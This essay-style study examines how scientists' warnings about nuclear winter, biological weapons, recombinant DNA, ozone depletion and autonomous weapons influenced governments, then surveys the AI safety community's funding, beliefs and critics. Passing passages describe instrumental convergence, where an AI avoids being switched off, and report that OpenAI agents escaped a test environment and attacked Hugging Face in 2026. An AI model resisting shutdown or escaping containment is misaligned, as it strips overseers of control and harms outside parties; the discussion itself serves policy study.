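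Research on nuclear winter again presented nuclear war as a threat to all of humanity. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science*, usually called TTAPS after their initials. They calculated that smoke from burning cities and dust from the explosions could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents for weeks or months, even in summer. Their main scenario assumed a 5,000-megaton war, but in their model 100 megatons used on cities also caused severe cooling. A successful first strike might therefore lead to starvation in the attacking country as well as the one it attacked. Sagan, already famous from television, had announced the results in a Sunday magazine two months earlier. He argued elsewhere that both sides should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter.

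The model was crude because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or oceans to moderate the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed a much smaller drop in temperature, and critics began to call this a "nuclear autumn". The dispute gave officials a reason to wait, much as Haas's account of experts would predict. Later models revived the fear of mass famine, but other researchers still question how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate significantly.

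The Pentagon conceded in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, but it kept its own framing and concluded that the finding strengthened the case for its existing policies, including President Reagan's planned missile shield. Reagan said that year that a nuclear war might ruin the earth and leave no winner. Soviet scientists ran similar models, and Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the results had been a great stimulus to act. He said this long after the event, however, and he had other reasons to cut weapons, such as their cost and the Chernobyl disaster. The scientists clearly got the attention of both governments, but it is much less certain that they brought about the arms reductions of 1987 and later.

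### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears tried to explain this mixed record in his doctoral dissertation. He defined macrosecuritisation as failing when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. Of the ten cases he compared, four were at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The six failures were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity.

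Sears found that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree or compete, because no world authority can act for humanity. Leaders may agree on extraordinary measures if they mainly see a common danger, but if they mainly see a danger to the nation, they fear one another more than the shared threat. Three conditions affect which view prevails: whether the distribution of power between states is stable, which domestic groups can influence the government and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. Opponents of treating AI as a national security matter have since adopted the theory.

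The 1946 talks fit this account well. The American monopoly was temporary, soldiers and legislators had more influence in Washington than physicists, and neither Truman nor Stalin fully shared the physicists' fears. But because every condition favoured failure, we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered.

A more serious doubt concerns how Sears defines failure. He counts a case as a success if states respond sufficiently, and for most of these dangers only an agreement among the great powers could be sufficient. Consensus then looks more like part of success than its cause, so finding that every failure lacked a consensus would not show why those cases failed. The theory avoids this problem only if researchers can first establish how each government saw the danger, for instance from private papers, and then check whether the three conditions predicted agreement. Sears does make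 one testable claim here, which is that the stability of the balance between rivals should matter. The Biological Weapons Convention and the missile-defence treaty both date from 1972, in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry alone does not prevent agreement, and by then the two sides had reached rough nuclear parity.

Sears's coding of partial successes is also open to challenge. In *Nathan Sears*, an admiring essay, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also suggests that the list leaves out a good example of great-power cooperation, missile defence. It is even stranger to count nuclear winter as a success, given that the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads. Part of the problem is the phrase "reduce or neutralise",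 because a treaty that removes a tenth of a danger has reduced it, but hardly anyone would say that it had secured humanity.

Applying a stricter standard, Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has ever succeeded, and they explain the failure differently. Modern states assume that political life will continue indefinitely, so anyone who says the bomb could end human history is challenging the system of sovereign states, whether or not they mean to. Officials within that system tend to "eternalise" the weapon, or see it as something humanity can live with permanently. They find this habit in both the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

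The years after the Cold War are a rough test of the two explanations. Rivalry between Washington and Moscow eased greatly, and both governments made deep cuts in their arsenals, as one would expect from Sears's argument. But neither came close to giving up its nuclear weapons, which suggests that rivalry was not the only reason they kept them.

### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but examines how states came to adopt the bomb and why they found it so hard to abandon. Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. In 1945 scientists and politicians disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures.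 By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances and military plans around the weapon, which made it hard to give up.

The other part is that the benefits and risks of nuclear weapons fall largely on different generations. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive if they do break out. The chance of such a war in any given year may be small, so each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the risk on to later ones. The article argues that relying on the bomb leads to catastrophe over a long enough period, but that leaders never find it in their interest to stop. This can happen even if everyone accepts that the threat is existential. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. Rendall (2022),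 in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, likewise expects governments and publics to keep putting more pressing concerns first, in part because the problem has no easy solution.

Sears describes a contest between two ideas of what needs protecting, which experts could in principle win at any time if the great powers came to agree. But if the lock-in argument is right, acting on experts' warnings gets harder even as accumulating evidence makes persuasion easier. The argument depends on two disputed estimates, of how many wars deterrence has prevented and how likely it is to fail. Someone who rates deterrence highly enough could accept everything else and still favor keeping nuclear weapons. Earlier warnings would not necessarily have helped either. The Franck Report correctly predicted the arms race a month before the first nuclear test, when the United States had no arsenal to give up.

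## What did expert warnings achieve with other technologies?

Scientists struggled to restrain governments over the atomic bomb because those governments believed that national survival depended on it. Scientists who warned about other technologies often did better. Biologists helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. In the mid-1970s molecular biologists largely wrote the safety rules for their own work on genetic engineering, and a decade later atmospheric scientists helped bring about a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, but governments have so far only held talks.

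### Biological weapons

In the 1960s the United States Army held stocks of the agents that cause anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases. Its tests of ways to spread them were almost entirely secret. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied these weapons for the government, wanted the programme to end. In 1966 he and the biochemist John Edsall started a petition asking President Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons. About 5,000 scientists signed it, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). Johnson made no public reply and did not change the policy.

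A series of accidents got far more attention. In 1968 a cloud of nerve agent drifted out of an army testing ground in Utah, and some 3,000 sheep died nearby. A television documentary about the programme followed in February 1969. That July the press reported an accident with a chemical weapon on Okinawa, where the Japanese government had not known that the Americans kept any. Members of Congress, many of whom had known almost nothing about the programme, began to demand reports on it. These events largely explain why the government reviewed its policy, but not why Nixon gave up biological weapons, since the accidents all involved chemical ones.

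The scientists had more influence on that choice. During the review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep both kinds of weapon. A panel of the president's science advisers, which included Meselson, replied that biological weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to take effect, so a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper. When the National Security Council met on 18 November 1969, only General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still defended the biological programme, and he did not press the point.

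Meselson also argued that the United States would lose by making biological weapons respectable, because they gave smaller nations an affordable means of mass destruction, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson*. He could put this directly to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a friend from Harvard, for whom he wrote papers during the review. Meselson cared about more than American advantage, but he asked officials to give up very little. This hardly counts as securitisation in the usual sense, because he was telling security officials that one of their weapons was useless.

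On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian), he also ordered officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately. Meselson had stressed the difference in his Senate testimony that April, so Nixon seems to have adopted an expert's frame. But Laird had his own reason for separating them. He wanted to keep chemical weapons and worried that opponents of biological warfare would turn against those too. In July, the British had also proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, because they thought a narrower treaty was more achievable.

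Admirers give Meselson most of the credit. At a symposium in his honour, the former defence secretary Ashton Carter said that nobody in the world had done more to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, gives him sole credit for Nixon's later decision to renounce toxins, poisons that living things produce. The timing offers some support for this, since the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates his paper on toxins to January 1970, and Nixon renounced them in February.

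There are other explanations for the 1969 decision. Nixon told his advisers that its public relations aspect was very important, and critics at home and abroad were attacking him over the use of herbicides in Vietnam. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* also calls it plausible that the renunciation was meant to mislead. Secret trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners may have wanted poorer countries to believe otherwise. That motive is close to Meselson's own reasoning, so it would not rule out his influence. But it would mean that some officials accepted his conclusion while privately doubting the claim that the weapons worked poorly.

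The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The scientists had helped to secure the ban, and the United States dismantled its arsenal. But the scientists had no way to make the Soviet Union do the same, and it secretly expanded its programme.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including some of the technique's inventors, used a letter in *Science* to ask researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance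 to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied, although no law required them to.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary laboratory bench, while riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They deferred a few experiments. The participants were divided. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to drop the restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they might be sued if someone fell ill, which seems to have helped focus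 the discussion.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Laboratories that ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. This is riskification in Corry's sense, since the scientists asked for safety margins rather than emergency powers.

They also kept control of the issue, despite opposition. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months in 1976, until a panel of residents recommended allowing them under slightly stricter rules. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but many biologists, including some who had warned of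 the risks, lobbied against them, and none passed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the end of the decade, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

This may be weak evidence of influence over government. The scientists were mostly regulating themselves, the state gave up almost nothing by accepting a short pause, and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, was only a few weeks old when the NIH guidelines appeared. The defeat of the bills in 1977 is better evidence, because Congress was then considering whether to take control away from the experts, though the new safety findings gave legislators a good reason not to.

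The organisers of Asilomar reached agreement partly by keeping the agenda narrow. They left out the use of genetic engineering in weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in its weapons programme. Treating the technology as a laboratory risk was a sensible response to the danger of accidents, but it did nothing about governments that intended harm.

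### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. More of that light would cause more skin cancer and crop damage. A large American maker of spray products gave up CFCs within about a year, and by late 1978 the United States had banned them in most spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, refused to admit a problem, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. The European Community only capped production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent.

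In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to little beyond research. Weeks later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out.

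In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which drew on more than thirty-five interviews and on American and United Nations files, Haas argued that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers from several countries had influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules on chlorofluorocarbons. Its members persuaded individual officials and in some cases took over the channels through which governments made decisions. Haas thought their most important achievement was changing the conduct of the United States and DuPont, because this altered the choices open to every other government and firm.

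Some of this influence depends on how the expert community is defined. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members Haas identified. They include Molina, Rowland and NASA scientists, but also two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so if he counts as a member, the community was bound to influence the American position. The case for expert influence is stronger if officials like Benedick formed their views by listening to the scientists than if they already wanted a treaty and found the science helpful.

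Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubted that the scientists had a shared conclusion to pass on. In 1987 computer models gave different estimates of how much ozone would be lost, and nobody had yet proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. She thought the scientists' findings mattered a great deal, but gave more credit to "knowledge brokers", people in government agencies who understood the science and did much of the framing by choosing how to present it to their superiors. American brokers emphasised that the chemicals stay in the atmosphere so long that waiting for proof could mean decades of damage. The same studies could have supported a more relaxed policy. Negotiators officially left the hole out of their calculations, but Litfin thought it had made the case for precaution much easier to believe.

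*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that companies were central because ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than many other environmental problems did. Falkner rejects the usual view that governments set standards and companies adapt, though he concedes it is partly true. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 it supported international limits. By then, American producers had good reason to fear that Congress would restrict them but not their European competitors. When a senator asked Benedick in 1987 whether bills threatening such restrictions had helped him negotiate a strong treaty, he said they had.

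Comparing countries and dates helps a little in choosing between these accounts. British officials could read the same papers as their American colleagues, and a British team had discovered the ozone hole. Yet Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries made CFCs for export, resisted strict controls until 1988, so the science alone was not enough to win its support. But DuPont's conduct suggests that scientific findings could influence a company. In early March 1988 it told senators that it saw no need for a drastic cut. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The substitutes it was developing made that promise affordable, but they do not explain why DuPont made it that month.

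Sears counted ozone as a partial success for macrosecuritisation, but governments mostly dealt with it as a risk. They compared the cost of new refrigerants with the number of cancers avoided, and American economists found the ozone treaty well worth its cost for the United States alone. The treaty also required regular reviews by scientific and technical panels, so experts kept helping to tighten the rules. Climate treaties have been much less effective, although many campaigners expected climate change to follow the same path. Fossil fuels had far more uses than the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no cheap replacement at the time.

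### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In July 2015, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, was one of the most active signatories. The signatories predicted an arms race that would make these weapons as cheap and common as assault rifles, and they cited the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on weapons made from their own sciences. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from advanced technology, organised the letter and later helped produce a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students.

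The researchers joined an existing campaign. Human Rights Watch and its partners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments started discussing the weapons in Geneva in 2014. The letter therefore cannot have put the subject on the agenda, though it gave diplomats a technical reason to take it seriously. The campaigners' main frame also differs from the one AI safety researchers tend to use. Most campaigners ask who is responsible when a machine kills a civilian, and whether a machine can apply the laws of war. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch published before the 2026 talks, lists unlawful killings and algorithmic bias among the dangers. It also quotes a campaigner who called the dangers "existential", but the case for a treaty does not depend on a threat to human survival.

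The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that, before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions.

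The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, after diplomats had argued through the night over a few words. They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and left its legal status open. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The chairman called the agreement a significant achievement, and it does let the expert group continue its work. Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines in the 1990s, which could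 produce a binding treaty but probably without the main arms producers.

The 2015 letter made much the same argument as Meselson: cheap weapons would spread to terrorists and dictators, so powerful countries should want to ban them. The argument has not led to a ban so far, probably for military reasons. A country with nuclear weapons could give up anthrax without feeling weaker, but a drone that can find its own target is useful to an army whose enemy jams radio signals, as the war in Ukraine has made obvious to defence ministries. A ban would also be hard to check, since a drone flown by a person may need only a change of software to attack on its own. Companies have been divided. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, signed the letter, while arms makers and newer defence firms compete to sell the weapons.

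### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main frame | Cost to states | Industry position | Level of influence reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | National interest, with moral objections | Low for the United States, which had nuclear weapons | Little at stake | Measures, but no control over Soviet conduct |
| Recombinant DNA | Managed risk | Very low | Hardly any industry until 1976 | Control, for several years |
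| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Managed risk, worldwide | Moderate, and lower as substitutes appeared | Opposed at first; DuPont backed limits from 1986 | Measures, with shared framing and some control |
| Autonomous weapons | Humanitarian law, with warnings of an arms race | High for states that expect to fight | Divided | Attention and part of the frame |

Experts achieved most where governments had least to lose, but they also partly determined what officials thought they would lose. Meselson and his colleagues convinced Laird, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs, that biological weapons were worth little, and DuPont's chemists resumed looking for substitutes because of the prospect of regulation. The explanation that officials did what suited them is therefore weaker than it first appears, unless researchers can establish what losses officials expected before any scientist spoke to them.

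Four cases cannot show how much each cause mattered. Autonomous weapons differ from recombinant DNA in their cost to states, their military value, the size of the industry and the number of governments that must agree, and any of these differences might explain the different results. The sample is also biased, because historians write about warnings that governments heeded or that became famous, and many others were probably ignored. The cases are not fully independent, since the 2015 signatories had studied the earlier bans and copied their methods.

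The biologists at Asilomar and the atmospheric scientists obtained rules without persuading anyone to adopt emergency measures. These cases are few, but they are enough to show that experts do not always need securitisation to get governments to act.

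## What do AI safety researchers agree on, and what do they tell governments?

AI safety researchers are harder to identify than the biologists at Asilomar, most of whom worked with the technique they were warning about. They include computer scientists, philosophers and economists, and they work for companies, universities, charities and governments. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want the field to adopt the obvious definition, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including a study of racial bias in hiring software. But they point out that people in the field tend to describe its goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Researchers who study bias usually call their own field AI ethics, and each group collaborates mostly with its own members. The narrower safety group matters more here,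 because its members are the ones asking governments to treat AI as a danger to survival.

### Money and careers

The field is small. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a page on an unofficial wiki, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, a little over half of them on technical research. It puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024.

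Much of this money comes from a few people who grew rich in technology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The most influential donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly another large donor in 2022, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Having so few donors probably makes the community more cohesive, but it also lets opponents say that its members agree because the same people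 pay them.

The donors paid for training as well as research. A student might join a university reading group, take an online course, and then spend a few months on a fellowship such as ERA in Cambridge or MATS in Berkeley. According to the wiki, 37 per cent of the people who took one such course in 2022 went on to work full-time in AI safety, though many of them may have intended to anyway. Others go into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Moskovitz's foundation has funded, pays for fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some senior researchers have also moved into government, which gives them access that Franck and his colleagues did not have in 1945. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI institute, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of AI safety at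 its American counterpart.

### Is this an epistemic community?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety researchers form an epistemic community. They examined four activities through which the community recruits members and produces knowledge: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their definition is easier to meet than Haas's because it requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, while his also requires shared beliefs about causes and a policy aim. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* later used their study in its own criticism of the field.

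Ahmed and her colleagues trace the members' values to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Someone who holds both views has a strong reason to worry about even a small chance of extinction, because extinction would prevent every future life. But people can object to a technology that might kill everyone alive without holding either view, so the community can recruit well beyond the movement that started it.

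A central causal belief is instrumental convergence, the idea that an advanced AI system would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off, whatever its final goal. The system could therefore be dangerous without being malicious or conscious. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers firmly rejected the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (average 1.29). They were less sure that drives for self-preservation will emerge spontaneously in advanced systems (average 3.71, not far above the 3.35 of other academics). These figures come from only about ten people, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the work, so they are weak evidence that safety researchers agree more about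 the danger than about how it would arise.

Members also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Palisade says its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to accept. In September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's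 human extinction warning*). Haas's definition allows such disagreement, and either Irving's or Nanda's estimate would justify drastic precautions.

Haas's third feature, shared tests of validity, is harder to establish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of the strengths of academia. Arguments circulate on forums where readers vote on them, and donors offer prizes for the best ones. Forecasting is a stricter test, because events can prove a forecaster wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group whose views are fairly common in the community. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to something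 extremely bad, such as human extinction. Outsiders can use a contest to score these people's predictions of how fast AI will improve in a given year, but no contest can test their belief that the improvement could end in catastrophe, so outsiders have to judge the argument for it themselves.

The policy aim is the weakest of the four, because AI safety researchers have no single measure that nearly all of them support, whereas the whale scientists in Haas's special issue could ask for catch limits. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), while others help build the most advanced models. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly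 of OpenAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would hurt them. These disagreements may not matter much, since Adler's arms-control experts were also divided and still helped bring about a treaty.

### How many other AI researchers share their fears?

An official who hears a warning from AI safety researchers may reasonably ask what the rest of the profession thinks, and surveys seem to give conflicting answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, found that the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. But in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3 per cent of researchers named existential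 risk as their greatest worry. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals; about 10% of those invited replied | The probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
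| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of papers in an online archive; response rate 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Field, published January 2025 | 111 people, mostly academics; about 10% of those invited | Agreement with nine statements on AI and its risks |

Most of the conflict between these surveys arises because they asked different questions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe during her lifetime and is almost certain that criminals will misuse this year's models. She would tell AI Impacts "5 per cent" and tell O'Donovan's team "misuse". She could also agree with both of Field's statements, that researchers should be concerned and that the danger is overstated, if she keeps hearing colleagues put the chance at 50 per cent. Since 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed with the first statement and 43 per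 cent with the second, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both.

Each question also encourages certain answers. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts supplies the frightening scenario and then treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Wording affects the answers so much that nobody should treat the 10 per cent as a measurement. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same chance only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of 69 years, in AI Impacts' previous round.

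The UCL question has the opposite bias, because it allows only one worry and people tend to name what is in the news. The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from "existential risk" (3.4 per cent). Together the four categories come to about 10 per cent at most, since one answer could fall into several. That would be close to malicious use, the largest category at 10.6 per cent. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", though she thinks such fears are a small part of the picture.

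The samples differ too. O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had posted a paper in four broad fields, including people who apply AI tools in other sciences, and 77 per cent of those who answered worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in the most competitive venues. It thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. In all three surveys about nine people in ten did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried or annoyed by the subject. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average estimate of about 50 per cent among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the topic, compared with 16 per cent on a similar question among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

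Field suggests another explanation for the disagreement, which is that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, and members of the first tended to know less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. But people who find an idea convincing are more likely to read about it, which would also explain why the first camp knew less. Field also had respondents read a short passage on AI, in most cases a warning about the risks, and their views hardly changed.

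Concern seems to have grown. The median estimate in AI Impacts' survey doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. In a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, nearly 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The survey was small, and almost half of its respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

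Safety researchers can tell ministers that many of their colleagues consider human extinction from AI a real possibility, but not that most AI researchers think preventing it should be the top priority. Ministers can also easily find a distinguished researcher who says it should not be. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction close to zero.

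### The case for putting present harms first

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One paper defined intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few considered who would own such systems or what infrastructure they would need. The reviewers argue that because nobody can prove or disprove these predictions, regulators have to ask how plausible they are, and should pay more attention to how companies and governments use AI now. Such critics worry about harms such as the power of a few large companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and police use of AI tools against vulnerable groups. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise want policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern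 the public.

These critics worry that speculation takes attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, and that they need to spend more time on AI's effects on civil rights. In Floyd's terms, such critics are often pre-emptors of securitisation. They want governments to deal with AI through ordinary law, in a process that gives the people it affects a say.

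The review covers only papers in two academic databases, so it is less damaging to AI safety researchers than it looks. Much of their work appears on forums and in unreviewed papers, and their main argument does not require machines to be sentient. Still, researchers who avoid peer review are partly responsible when outsiders miss their best arguments. The review also counts the investor Marc Andreessen among those who moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly dismissed such fears. Its search ended in September 2024, before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Loss of control is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, although that attack came nowhere near threatening humanity.

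The two sets of concerns compete more over budgets than over laws. A duty to test models and report incidents could protect both welfare claimants and humanity, but money a regulator spends testing whether a model can help make a virus cannot be spent checking a welfare algorithm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest judging each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whether the harm is present or future. This is sensible, but officials must still compare a well-documented injustice with a catastrophe whose probability experts put anywhere from zero to near certainty.

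### Humanity or the nation?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have made the most direct study of what American experts and officials say is in danger. They analysed twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", some of which they added after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most frequent with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383.

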